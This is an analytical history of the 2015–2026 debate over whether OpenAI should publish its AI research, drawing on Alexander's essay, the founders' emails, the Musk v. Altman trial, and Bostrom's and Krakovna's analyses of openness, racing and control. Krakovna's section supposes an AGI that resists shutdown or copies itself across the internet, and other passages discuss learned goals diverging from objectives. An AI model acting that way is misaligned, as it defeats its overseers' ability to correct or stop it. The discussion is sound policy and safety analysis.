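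Expensive computing also weakens the founders' argument. They wanted everyone to have AI, but publishing a system does not help people who cannot afford to run it. Hibbard did not expect many roughly equal AIs even after a slow takeoff. He thought the owners of early systems would spend the earnings on making them more intelligent, leaving latecomers further behind. If so, publishing the code would not give many careless developers powerful AI, but it would also do little to prevent concentrated power.

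The protection may not last, because computing was getting cheaper and a published program remains available after the price has fallen. Murphy noted that anyone could already rent a great deal of computing for a short time, and he thought that regulating it would be like regulating access to air. An anonymous reader disagreed, arguing that advanced computers depend on a few extremely expensive chip factories, which a determined opponent could disable. Murphy thought society would never give up its computers. Neither considered a milder measure, such as tracking who buys the most powerful chips.

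What a developer publishes also matters. Alexander had Dr. Amoral download "the plans" in one passage and "the program" in another, as if they were equally useful. Training a model usually takes far more computing than running it once, so the expense of computing hinders someone who has only the published research more than someone who has the weights. In 2026, Alexander wrote in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he had objected to OpenAI's plan before people knew about "compute, training, or scaling", and had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could simply leak.

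If computing power is the limit on AI development, Alexander's argument is still a reason not to publish a finished system that a careless company or government could afford to run, but it is a much weaker reason not to publish ideas. The shortage of computing power that keeps out careless developers also makes a hard takeoff less likely.

### Who watches Dr. Good?

Alexander objected to OpenAI's openness, not its existence. In the comments on Slate Star Codex, he wrote that he would have been pretty happy with the laboratory if it had worked in secret to build the biggest lead it could over Dr. Amoral, and had used nothing until it was fairly sure the result was safe. He also praised MIRI for doing abstract safety research early, because Dr. Good would lose hardly any time to Dr. Amoral if he could plug in work others had already finished.

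Hibbard asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was really good. Alexander had defined Dr. Good by his caution, but a cautious developer can still want power. A tyrant also has reason to test his AI thoroughly, because he needs it to obey him. Alexander's plan addresses the control problem, but whether it solves the political problem depends on the character of whoever wins.

A reader called vV_Vv thought secrecy would favour less cautious developers. Profit-seeking companies already did much of the most innovative AI research, and competition pushed them to build the smartest system as fast as they could, so vV_Vv thought they resembled Dr. Amoral more than a million hobbyists did. If the work were public, outsiders could find safety flaws the companies had missed, and governments could step in. Another reader, HlynkaCG, saw the main threat as a strong AI that someone developed in secret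 and nobody else noticed until too late. HlynkaCG thought that if more people understood how such systems worked, somebody would be more likely to recognise one or develop a defence.

Hibbard wanted public opinion to turn so strongly against large secret projects that the best researchers would refuse to join them. His model was the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company had used trade secrecy to protect a lie about what its emissions software did, and car owners were furious when they found out. He admitted that open source might help Dr. Evil or Dr. Amoral, but he expected governments to detect and stop their projects, which would use a lot of computing and have to interact with the world.

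The Volkswagen case supports inspection more clearly than publication. A regulator with the right to examine the code could have caught the company without giving the software to anyone else. Hibbard's plan for catching secret projects is also weakest where the danger may be greatest, because a government is unlikely to shut down its own project and may be unable to shut down another country's. Still, he identified a real problem with Alexander's preference, which is that outsiders can't tell whether a secret laboratory is cutting corners.

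### Open now, closed later

A reader named Chris suggested that OpenAI could get the benefits of both policies by publishing while AI was weak and stopping if its research showed that a fast takeoff was becoming likely. Until then, openness would help prevent companies or armies from gaining too great an advantage with ordinary AI, and the public would learn about the approaching danger instead of a military laboratory discovering it in secret.

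Alexander's estimate of 40 years or more makes this proposal attractive, since OpenAI was unlikely to publish the plan for a superintelligence in its first years. But it is difficult to know when to stop publishing. In a hard takeoff, the warning may come too late, after researchers have published most of the ideas that lead up to it. Another reader, Arndt, doubted that people would stop even if they saw the danger, because some powerful person with enough scientists would not care about the risk.

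James Babcock, who also commented on the essay, thought the word "safely" in the launch announcement had originally left OpenAI this option. He reported that somebody had silently removed the word two days after the launch. He guessed that the founders were trying to recruit researchers who disliked any mention of disaster, which he found more frightening than the promise itself.

Alexander ended the essay less confidently than he had begun it. Musk and others behind OpenAI had read Bostrom and worried about AI risk, so he hoped they knew something he did not. People in the field had given him the impression that competition was intensifying, and he wondered whether OpenAI was Dr. Good's desperate attempt to catch up by winning the help of academics and open-source programmers. He also hoped OpenAI had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. Its founders discussed that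 question in private emails after the essay reached them.

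## The founders' private emails about becoming less open

Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's founders through a competitor, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who emailed Musk about OpenAI on 2 January 2016. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces his message and the replies.

### The exchange of 2 January 2016

Hassabis wrote to Musk that he had seen interviews in which Musk, Altman and others from OpenAI were "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI". He presumed Musk realised that this was no "panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem". He said there were many good arguments that OpenAI's approach was very dangerous and might increase the risk to the world, and he linked to *Should AI Be Open?* for some of the more obvious ones. He added that there were other important considerations, which he did not name, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

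Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders without comment. Sutskever replied with a summary of Alexander's concern, then wrote that as AI came closer it would "make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the laboratory's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once somebody had built it, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup", copying in Altman and Brockman.

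The email headers use different time zones, but only one reading of the times puts the messages in order. By that reading, Musk forwarded Hassabis's email about six minutes after it arrived, Sutskever replied about 50 minutes later, and Musk agreed five minutes after that. These were quick notes between colleagues on a weekend, so they are good evidence of what the founders thought but not of a settled policy.

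Hassabis had a stake in how open OpenAI was, because DeepMind competed with it for researchers and OpenAI was attracting them partly by promising to publish. But most of the case he put to Musk came from Alexander, who had no laboratory of his own.

### What Sutskever conceded

Sutskever's reasoning went as follows:

1. Suppose that a hard takeoff occurs and that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one.
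2. If OpenAI open-sources everything, someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware can easily build an unsafe AI.
3. That AI will undergo a hard takeoff.
4. So OpenAI should become less open as AI comes closer.

Sutskever presented the first three steps as Alexander's worry and didn't estimate how likely a hard takeoff was. But he disputed none of the steps and drew the conclusion that Alexander wanted, although Hassabis had asked for counter-arguments.

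Sutskever's rule is also broader than the argument behind it. The reader Chris had proposed that OpenAI publish until its research showed that a fast takeoff was becoming likely. Sutskever would have ended openness once AI was near, whether takeoff looked fast or slow. Alexander had conceded that OpenAI's plan made the most sense in a slow takeoff, so Sutskever's rule would end openness even in the case where the founders' public argument for it was strongest.

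Sutskever did not make the founders' public argument, that many AIs are safer than one, in his email. If OpenAI kept the science to itself, it might own the single dominant AI that Altman had warned Levy about. Everyone else would receive what Sutskever called the fruits, which could mean new medicines or cheap use of the system, but neither would let people resist the owner if it abused its power. To answer the control problem, Sutskever had given up the founders' answer to the political problem of ensuring that those who hold advanced AI use it for the common good, and he suggested no replacement in the email.

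He did accept the limit that several of Alexander's critics had pointed out, since he worried only about people with an overwhelming amount of hardware. In 2016 that meant a few large organisations, and Google was the one the founders most wanted to beat. Withholding the science would therefore both protect the world from a reckless rival and protect OpenAI's lead. An outsider who saw OpenAI stop publishing could not tell which of these was its aim.

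By using the word "unscrupulous", Sutskever also made the danger seem to come more from outsiders than it did in Alexander's essay. Alexander feared carelessness, and scrupulous people can be careless, particularly when they think a rival is about to overtake them. Secrecy reduces the risk only if the laboratory keeping the secret is careful.

### Openness as a way to hire

Recruitment was the only reason Sutskever gave for sharing everything in the early years. He may have had others he saw no need to repeat to Musk, but the founders had discussed the launch in similar terms a few weeks before. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a December 2015 email exchange in which Musk and Altman drafted the announcement, and Musk wrote that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent".

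This gives some support to James Babcock's guess that somebody removed the word "safely" from the announcement to avoid putting off recruits. The founders certainly wrote the announcement with recruits in mind, but these emails don't show who removed the word or why.

Bostrom's point that companies publish partly because able researchers insist on it thus applied to OpenAI too. If a laboratory plans to become less open later, researchers who joined because they could publish may object or leave when it needs them most. Sutskever did not say how OpenAI would handle this, or how it would recognise that AI was close enough to stop publishing. Bostrom's 2016 paper discusses the general question of starting open and becoming less open later.

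### Plans to hold things back before the launch

The founders were already discussing whether to withhold dangerous work before Alexander's essay appeared. In June 2015, Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people, including himself and Musk, would decide the unclear cases. In October he suggested that he and Musk start a Safety Board, which he called the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. In November, The Verge reports, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule.

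The January 2016 bylaws did not include the rule. But Altman had planned it only weeks before he assured the public, in an interview with Levy, that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone, so he already expected exceptions. He may have thought them too remote to mention, since nobody in 2015 was close to technology that could endanger humanity, but readers of the interview could not have known about them.

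Sutskever's private view is easier to reconcile with the written announcement, which he had signed. The original wording promised to distribute AI as broadly "as is possible safely", and a laboratory that becomes less open when openness is dangerous keeps that promise. But the word "safely" had disappeared from OpenAI's site almost three weeks before he wrote to Musk. OpenAI later restored a safety exception on its early "About" page. This was probably about a year after the emails, because OpenAI had 60 full-time staff by then and its tax return for 2016 lists 52 employees.

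Other private messages are closer to the public promise. In November 2015, Musk proposed the name "Freemind" because it conveyed "digital intelligence that will be freely available to all", which he called the opposite of DeepMind's approach. The phrase could mean that anyone can use the technology, or that anyone can also copy it. Anyone can search with Google, for example, without seeing its code. Altman's phrase "the tech belongs to the world", in the first email to Musk that Internal Tech Emails reproduces, is ambiguous in the same way.

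In May 2016, Brockman wrote to Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to speak to him, apparently because they feared OpenAI would persuade the public that closed-source AI was wrong. He planned to reassure them, writing that OpenAI had no problem with people keeping things proprietary and that "we may even generate revenue ourselves one day".

### Other reasons to close

In January 2016, Sutskever's only reason for becoming less open was the danger of giving advanced AI to the wrong people, but within two years the founders had others. In July 2017, Musk sent Sutskever and Brockman an article about Chinese AI and wrote that China "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and that this was perhaps another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path in which the non-profit would become a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually a government project.

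In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, gave Musk a commercial argument against open research. He wrote that OpenAI could not match Google's spending, and that continuing to do research in the open might make things worse by helping Google "for free". Google could easily copy any advance and immediately use it on a much larger scale. The founders had originally wanted openness to stop Google from controlling AI. Karpathy's argument implies that openness could instead help Google do so, because the company with the most computing power gains the most from published ideas. Lawrence had made a similar point about data in 2015.

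Karpathy's reason for becoming less open applies to any useful result, whether or not it is dangerous. It applied in 2018, when everyone thought advanced AI was still years away. By then OpenAI also needed far more money. OpenAI (2024) says it realised in early 2017 that AGI would require vast amounts of computing, and it later estimated the cost at billions of dollars a year. Investors who provide that much money usually expect the company to have something to sell that others cannot get for free.

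### How the emails became public

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, founded the rival laboratory xAI in 2023, and sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman at the end of February 2024. On 5 March OpenAI replied with a post on its website that reproduced several of Musk's emails, including the exchange of 2 January 2016, from which OpenAI had removed Hassabis's name. Musk withdrew the first suit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court in August. The same exchange became Exhibit 516 when the second suit, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in 2026. The exhibit shows Hassabis as the first sender, and The Verge lists it among the documents released on 1 May 2026.

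In the text of the post, OpenAI's founders quoted Sutskever as far as "totally OK to not share the science" and ended the quotation with an ellipsis. They left out his parenthetical remark about sharing everything to help recruitment. The remark supports both sides, because it confirms that OpenAI meant to publish everything for a time, as Musk maintained, but also shows that Musk agreed the policy was temporary.

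### The two readings

OpenAI cited the emails to argue that "the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI" and that Musk had understood this. It said the mission was to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, and that open source was one of several ways to do this, another being free access to its products.

Musk held that OpenAI had abandoned a founding commitment. In *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*, Metz and Ghaffary (2024) summarised his first suit as alleging that OpenAI's closeness to Microsoft, its largest investor, had undermined its original mission to create open-source technology free from undue corporate influence. Musk alleged in the complaint that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft.

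Musk's "Yup" is good evidence against the broadest version of his claim, that OpenAI had promised to publish the code of whatever it built, however powerful. Three weeks after the launch, he had agreed in writing that it didn't have to. His reply is much weaker evidence that he accepted what OpenAI later did. Sutskever had justified secrecy by the danger of a hard takeoff, and Musk could have accepted secrecy for that reason while still objecting to a company keeping its work private in order to sell it. OpenAI's "About" page had promised never to keep information private for private benefit.

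OpenAI made its firmest written commitment to openness in its certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015. There it stated that its specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, that the technology "will benefit the public", and that "the corporation will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

The promise to benefit the public is unconditional, but the corporation will only "seek" to open source, and only "when applicable". This fits Sutskever's view that openness was a means to public benefit. But the founders wrote open source into the legal purpose of a charity, where donors could rely on it, and they did not limit it to the years when OpenAI was hiring. They also did not say that safety could override it, though a lawyer could argue that "when applicable" covers that case.

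In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) claimed to have had "one mission" since its founding, to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. The certificate in OpenAI's California registration papers does not mention AGI. The Verge quotes a different version, which says that the corporation's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity and that it will seek to "distribute" its technology rather than open-source it. The Verge's wording probably comes from a later amendment, since the California copy bears a Delaware filing stamp from December 2015. If so, OpenAI eventually removed the words "open source" from its legal purpose.

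### The trial and the verdict

The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk testified that he chose to start OpenAI as a charity when he could have started it as a business. Robertson (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that Musk also said he would otherwise have created an open-source non-profit on his own.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, confronted Musk with the "Yup" email. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's running report, recounts that Savitt then asked whether xAI had open-sourced the advanced versions of its own model, Grok. "No, but it will," Musk replied. What xAI does with Grok has no bearing on what OpenAI promised in 2015, though the answer may have damaged Musk's credibility.

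On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted it at once and dismissed all his claims. The Free Press Journal explains that the law allowed three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk argued that he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. The jurors found that any harm to him had come before the cut-off dates for his three claims, which International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022.

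Musk had complained, at least about the lack of openness, well before those dates. In September 2020, after OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its language model GPT-3, he wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open". The next month he advised Altman by text message to "at least change the name".

The jury never decided what the founding promise meant because the claims were filed too late. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) notes that the court did not have to fully examine whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments. OpenAI's lawyers had denied that there was any binding agreement to remain purely a non-profit. Even a verdict for Musk might not have settled the question about openness, since the jurors could have found that Altman and Brockman misused a charity without deciding whether the charity had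 to publish its code.

Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. In the summer of 2026, International Business Times still reported only that he intended to appeal. By then, the Ninth Circuit had received an appeal from xAI, but in a separate case that accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

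## The kinds of openness distinguished in 2016

Sutskever wrote about openness as a single quantity that OpenAI could reduce as AI came closer. In his 2016 paper on the subject, Bostrom instead called it "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees", meaning that a laboratory can be more open about some things than about others. It can publish all its code and keep its plans secret, or do the reverse.

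Each scale also goes further than people tend to assume. Bostrom pointed out that a laboratory could put webcams in its offices so outsiders could follow its meetings, or hire out its staff as consultants to groups working on similar problems. Even the most open laboratories of 2016 did nothing like this. He therefore asked what somewhat more openness would do, rather than whether AI should be open or closed.

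When Bostrom wrote "openness" without qualification, he meant releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. Most of his general conclusions are about these practices, and he assessed the other kinds of openness separately. The paper came out as a technical report in 2016, and a revised version in the journal *Global Policy* in May 2017 kept the same conclusions. Bostrom thanked DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, for their comments, along with many researchers who worked on AI risk.

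### Bostrom's verdict on each kind

| Kind of openness | What the laboratory shares | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Papers, algorithms, ideas and programs | Good in the near term, risky as advanced AI approaches |
| Data | The examples its systems learn from | Much like science and code, with privacy to protect |
| Safety techniques | Ways to control AI, and analysis of its risks | Good, if it does not give away too much else |
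| Capabilities and expectations | What its systems can do, and how fast it expects progress | Mixed |
| Goals and governance | Its aims and values, and how it makes decisions | Generally welcome |

Bostrom worried that, in the long term, sharing science and code would make the race to build advanced AI closer and leave the leader less able to slow down for safety work.

Bostrom wrote in an endnote that many data sets are useful mainly for one application, and that researchers who want to improve the technology can often use a different one. A company that wants to sell a program for reading hospital scans needs those scans, for example, while a researcher testing a new learning method may do just as well with photographs of cats. Lawrence had treated data as what mattered most, but he was concerned with who would have the best products, while Bostrom was concerned with who could invent better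 methods. Bostrom's reasoning fits later language models less well, because they learn from text on almost every subject, and one good collection of text serves both research and many applications.

Bostrom favored openness most strongly for safety techniques. He argued that developers can deceive themselves more easily about their AI's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback about what it can do. Outsiders may correct that bias, so he wanted laboratories to share what they knew about risks and control methods and to let external researchers contribute, provided that this did not reveal too much sensitive information of other kinds. That condition can be hard to meet when a safety technique also makes a system more useful. For example, a method that gets an AI to follow instructions reliably is valuable to anyone who wants to sell the AI or misuse it.

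Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare. If they can see what AI can do and how quickly it is improving, they can forecast the risks better and spend more on solutions when needed. But Bostrom cited the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams that know one another's capabilities take less care.

Bostrom also considered sharing information only with selected audiences. People who trust experts might point to Europe's quarrel over genetically modified crops, in which wide public debate seems to have delayed useful technology. Supporters of direct democracy would answer that programmers, executives and officials have interests of their own and should not decide such matters for everyone. Bostrom did not take a side. Selective disclosure would also let a laboratory report its progress to a regulator without telling its rivals, an advantage he did not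 mention. The race model gives no reason to object to that, because the extra danger comes from what the competing teams know.

Bostrom welcomed openness about goals and governance because it should help projects whose aims appeal to many people and might also build trust. A developer that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to neglect safety to win. He suggested that competitors own shares in one another, set up joint research ventures or pledge to collaborate, perhaps with a neutral third party to monitor their progress.

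Published goals are less convincing than shares in a rival. Any laboratory can say that it wants to benefit humanity, and Hibbard's question about how anyone would know that Dr. Good was really good applies here too. A company that owns part of its rival makes money if the rival wins.

Bostrom judged the kinds of openness separately only to the extent that a laboratory can share one kind of information without revealing much about another. Often it can't, because demonstrating a new ability can by itself help competitors, as he had argued in *Information Hazards*.

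### Why near-term openness looked good

Bostrom based his favourable view of openness in the near term on economics. Any number of people can use a program or an idea at the same time, so a laboratory that gives away its existing work spreads the benefits at almost no cost. He expected the effect to be small because so much AI research was already public.

The effect on future work is less clear. Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter hold that firms invent partly because they hope to profit from a temporary monopoly. If competitors can copy every idea at once, a firm may earn too little to pay for the research. Bostrom thought other motives would survive, such as the head start an inventor keeps while others are copying. Openness would also save the cost of negotiating over patents, and companies would duplicate less of each other's research. He could not say which effects would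 be stronger if a law or a change in custom pushed all developers to be more open.

Bostrom thought that giving more people the use of existing technology could justify such a rule even if it slowed progress slightly, but not if it slowed progress a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that openness makes AI 10 per cent more valuable today by spreading it more widely, and that without the rule the technology would improve by 20 per cent a year. If openness cuts that rate to 19 per cent, the open world stays ahead for about 11 years. If it cuts the rate to 15 per cent, the closed world overtakes it in a little over two years.

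A single laboratory that chooses to publish is a different case, because everyone else can still profit from secrecy. Bostrom judged that this would probably speed up progress, especially in theory or production methods. He was less sure about research aimed at a product that competes directly with commercial ones. He cited a 2003 model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which free inventions funded by philanthropists can displace so much commercial research that growth falls. In 2016, OpenAI also relied on donations and gave its work away, though its research was mostly general and not tied to a product.

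Faster progress is desirable only if the technology does more good than harm. Bostrom noted that road accidents killed an estimated 1.2 million people a year and that AI drivers might eventually prevent most of these deaths. He also listed harmful uses, including autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and the surveillance of dissidents. He thought publishing the code for autonomous weapons was clearly undesirable, but he did not think basic research could be sorted in the same way, since a general learning method has both good and bad uses, such as recognising pedestrians and recognising targets.

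Nick Bostrom concluded that near-term openness was mostly beneficial. He admitted that this judgement depended largely on extrapolating from past technology, which had made people much richer despite the harm it did. Such extrapolation is reasonable for tools like Gym but unreliable for a technology that behaves unlike anything before it.

### Starting open and closing later

If openness is good now and dangerous later, a laboratory could publish while AI is weak and stop in time. The reader Chris had suggested this to Alexander, and Sutskever had suggested it privately to Musk. Bostrom gave a reason why publishing early might do little harm. If advanced AI is far off, whatever a laboratory publishes today would probably have spread by the time it arrives anyway, so secrecy would not preserve a lead.

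But he also saw that the plan undermines one of the main reasons for openness. People wanted laboratories to publish partly so that no small group could keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. A laboratory that can stop publishing whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share those benefits. It cannot take back what it has already released, but people are worried about who will benefit from a system that does not exist yet.

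The race model's formula, *s* = μ/(*en*), gives a rough estimate of how much a credible promise to share reduces risk. When μ and the enmity *e* both equal 1, two laboratories face a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Suppose each promises to share if it wins, and a fully trusted promise would cut *e* to 0.5. With full trust, both choose complete safety and the model's risk falls to zero. If each thinks the other is only 50 per cent likely to keep its word, *e* falls to 0.75 and the chance of disaster is still about 33 per cent. If neither believes the other, it stays at 50 per cent.

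Bostrom thought early openness could become hard to abandon if publishing became a firm custom among researchers, or if developers made commitments they could not easily escape. This would make a laboratory's promise to stay open more believable. But constraints that stop a laboratory from abandoning openness for selfish reasons can also stop it from doing so for good ones. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation left the laboratory free to abandon openness, so the document did little to reassure anyone who doubted OpenAI's intentions.

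A laboratory could avoid part of this problem by committing to share money or access instead of code. If rivals owned shares in one another, as Bostrom suggested, the losers would benefit from the winner's AI without seeing how it worked. But they would have to trust the winner to honour the arrangement, and a company with a vastly superior AI might be able to ignore the courts.

In another endnote, Bostrom raised an objection to starting open at all. If switching from closed to open is easier than the reverse, because published secrets cannot be recovered, a laboratory that begins by publishing gives up an option it may want later. OpenAI itself later considered becoming more open after years of growing more secretive. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman said in early 2025 that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness and needed a different open source strategy. He added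 that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not their highest priority. OpenAI could still choose to open up, but outsiders had no assurance that it ever would.

### Krakovna's compromise

Krakovna's *Clopen AI*, published in August 2016, said AI development should be a mixture of open and closed, because complete secrecy and complete openness both seemed very bad. The title comes from the mathematical term for a set that is both open and closed.

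She divided information about AI into technical and strategic. Technical information includes papers, data and source code. Strategic information includes goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards. She took from Bostrom the view that openness about strategy is probably good in both the short and the long run, while technical openness is good at first but may later intensify the race. This simplifies Bostrom's position, since he was undecided about openness on forecasts and capabilities. Her categories also don't distinguish safety techniques, which he most wanted laboratories to share, from other technical information.

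She separated kinds of technical information that Bostrom had mostly discussed together. She favored sharing papers and data, which she considered more essential to research and less dangerous than code. A reader who has only the paper may struggle to reproduce a neural network's results, partly because researchers have to tune the network's settings by trial and error, and partly because computers differ. The protection this difficulty provides varies a good deal between systems, as Murphy's story of his classmate's translation program suggests.

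She favored releasing some code but not all of it. She thought releasing everything needed to run an AGI would be extremely unsafe, particularly before thorough testing, because the AGI might be impossible to shut down or to stop from copying itself across the internet. But she also thought releasing no code was a bad idea, because researchers had strong reasons to share at least some of it. Sharing would let others credit and check their work, and some parts of the code could help with safety.

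Krakovna's example was the objective function, the part of a program that scores how well the system is doing. She proposed publishing it without the optimization code, which changes the system to raise its score. People could then see what the AI was designed to achieve, and judge whether that represented society's values, without learning how to build it. She thought the objective was the part the public would find most important and easiest to understand.

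Publishing a system's objective would expose a developer who had openly written a selfish one, but it would miss other problems. Outsiders would need a way to confirm that the system actually used the published objective, and Volkswagen had recently lied about its software. A system can also learn goals other than the one its objective rewards, as in Alexander's example of evolution and contraceptives. If a program's objective is to imitate the examples it receives, its values and behaviour depend on those examples, so an outsider would have to inspect the data.

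Krakovna recognised that it is hard to check what a company shares, or to force it to be open or secret. But she saw little downside in written guidelines and urged the leading AI companies to agree on a joint set for the short and the long term. Voluntary guidelines would give researchers at the large companies a standard to appeal to when their employer wanted to publish something dangerous or hide something outsiders ought to see, though they would not restrain Dr. Amoral.

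She and Bostrom agreed on most of the main points, including the dangers of sharing code for advanced AI and the value of being open about goals. They differed most on data. She considered it, like papers, fairly safe to share, while he thought it raised much the same issues as code. No dangerous systems had been released yet, so neither had evidence from real cases.

### OpenAI's promise on Bostrom's scales

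OpenAI's founding announcement is much more open in some of these ways than in others. It is most open about science and source code, though even there the founders only encouraged publication. Andrej Karpathy told an interviewer that month that OpenAI would share by default but was "not obligated to share everything", and that its name was in that sense a misnomer. Fan (2015), in *Inside OpenAI*, also asked what would happen if the laboratory found an algorithm that could lead to superintelligence. Karpathy compared this to the gene-editing technique CRISPR, whose dangers scientists had just met in Washington to discuss, and said "we'd have to talk about it".

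Karpathy also thought that software tools count for less than research results. He told Fan that TensorFlow and Torch, the programming libraries that Google and Facebook publicly supported, were "tiny specks" of those companies' research, because they help people do research without giving them results to build on. By the same standard, OpenAI's Gym and Universe would count for less than research results.

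The announcement contains no promise about data. Karpathy expected OpenAI to make its own data sets or use public ones, and perhaps at some point to use data from Musk's companies or from start-ups that Y Combinator had funded. He did not say whether OpenAI would publish the sets it made, and it might not have the right to publish data borrowed from a company.

OpenAI did not promise to share safety techniques either, and at first it would have had few to share. Karpathy said OpenAI was not then actively working on AI safety and much of its planned research looked conventional. OpenAI said little about capabilities and expectations, writing only that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. Its later statement about sharing plans and capabilities along the way went further.

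OpenAI's founding announcement gave the organization's aim, the names of its leaders and donors, and the size of the pledges. It did not specify who would decide whether a result was too dangerous to release, although Altman had proposed a Safety Board to Musk two months earlier.

Altman's broader promise in the Levy interview scores much higher on some of the same scales, since it covers data sets and safety techniques as well as code. It does not cover plans or forecasts, which are not usually considered products.

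OpenAI's written promise was therefore strongest for science and code, the kinds of openness that worried Bostrom most in the long run. It left out safety techniques, which he was surest should be shared. He would not have seen much harm in this in 2015, when advanced AI was distant. The promise would become a problem only if OpenAI kept it unchanged as its systems grew powerful.

### No separate place for weights

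Neither Bostrom nor Krakovna discussed trained weights as a separate item that a laboratory might publish or withhold. The omission was understandable in 2016, because a typical trained network did one narrow job, such as labelling photographs.

Weights do not fit well under either "code", which programmers write, or "data", which people collect, because the computer produces them during training. Under Bostrom's usual definition, a laboratory that published all its papers and source code would count as fully open even if it kept the weights to itself. If it instead published the weights of a powerful model without a paper or training code, it would count as closed, even though anyone with the right computers could run its AI.

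Including weights also changes Bostrom's reasoning about competition. He expected that developers with the same code would still differ in computing power and data. Published weights give recipients much of the benefit of both, because the model has already been trained with the original developer's computing power and data, though recipients still lack the means to train a better model from scratch.

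Krakovna's compromise is harder to apply to weights than to code. A programmer can separate the objective function from the optimization code because people write them as separate parts, but a model's values and abilities are mixed together in the same set of numbers, so a developer cannot publish the values without the abilities. Krakovna also considered papers safer than code because their results are difficult to reproduce, and that difficulty disappears when the finished network is available to download.

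By 2019 developers were deciding separately whether to release a model's weights. *Ovid’s Unicorns*, an article by the law firm Linklaters, lists the data set, the training code and the model weights among the things OpenAI declined to release when it announced GPT-2. After 2023 many companies published their weights but kept the training data private, so people argued over whether such models were open. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, released its first definition of open-source AI in October 2024. That definition requires the weights, the code and information about the data.

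## Bostrom's analysis of openness, racing and control

The longer half of Bostrom's 2016 paper covers the last stage before someone builds superintelligence, and his doubts about sharing science and code concern that stage. He asked how openness would affect the control problem and the political problem of how the system's owners use it. A policy can help with one problem and worsen the other. For example, a careful laboratory with a long lead has time to work on control, but everyone else has to trust it.

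He thought openness might affect these problems by speeding up AI development, making the race between developers closer, and drawing in more outsiders.

### Faster progress

If AI develops faster, people have less time to solve the control problem. This would matter less if openness sped up safety research equally. But Bostrom expected safety researchers to share most of their work anyway, so a general move toward openness would help them less than it helped people making AI more capable. He added that safety work might be harder to divide among scattered contributors. Suppose superintelligence is 25 years away and a solution to the control problem is 24 years away. If openness brings superintelligence forward by two years and the solution by only six months, superintelligence arrives six months before the solution.

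If AI arrived earlier, people would also get its medicines and wealth sooner, and a superintelligence might prevent other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Bostrom could not say whether arriving earlier would help with the political problem, because that depends on how world politics changes over decades.

Bostrom gave all these effects little weight because he did not expect slightly more openness to change the speed of AI development much. That is reasonable for the choice OpenAI faced, as one laboratory in a field that already published a lot. The argument is weaker for a rule requiring every developer to publish everything, because he had found it hard to predict how such a rule would affect progress, even in the medium term.

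### Losing the option to pause

Bostrom was much more concerned about how close the race would be. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data. More groups can then build AI close to the world's best, and the leader is less far ahead.

The leading team needs that margin because making the AI safe may take time. Some control mechanisms might depend on the details of the system, so nobody could build them until the rest of the AI was nearly finished. Bostrom's example is a control solution that takes six months to design, install and test once the AI is otherwise fully working. A team that is a year ahead can do this work and still finish first, but a team that is only two months ahead will lose its lead four months before the work is done.

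Being overtaken matters mainly because the next team may be less careful. The more teams there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait. Alexander had made a similar argument about Dr. Amoral. Bostrom also explains why a developer who understands the danger might not stop. If pausing would only give the lead to a less careful team, the developer may decide that it is safer to cut testing short and stay in front.

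Making an AI safe may also reduce its performance. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In a close race, a team that accepts such a handicap may lose to one that does not. A team with a long lead could use the slow version while it looked for a better method of control. If safe AI were permanently less effective, the leader might still have time to arrange a worldwide agreement that stopped anyone from launching the more effective but more dangerous kind.

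How much publication shortens a lead depends on where the lead came from. A laboratory might be twelve months ahead, eight of them because of secret algorithms and four because it has more computers. If it published the algorithms, it would keep only four months, which is too few for Bostrom's six months of safety work. If the computers accounted for eight months and the algorithms for four, it could publish and keep eight months, which is enough. Hibbard's expectation that only a few institutions would have enough computing therefore weakens both this argument and Alexander's.

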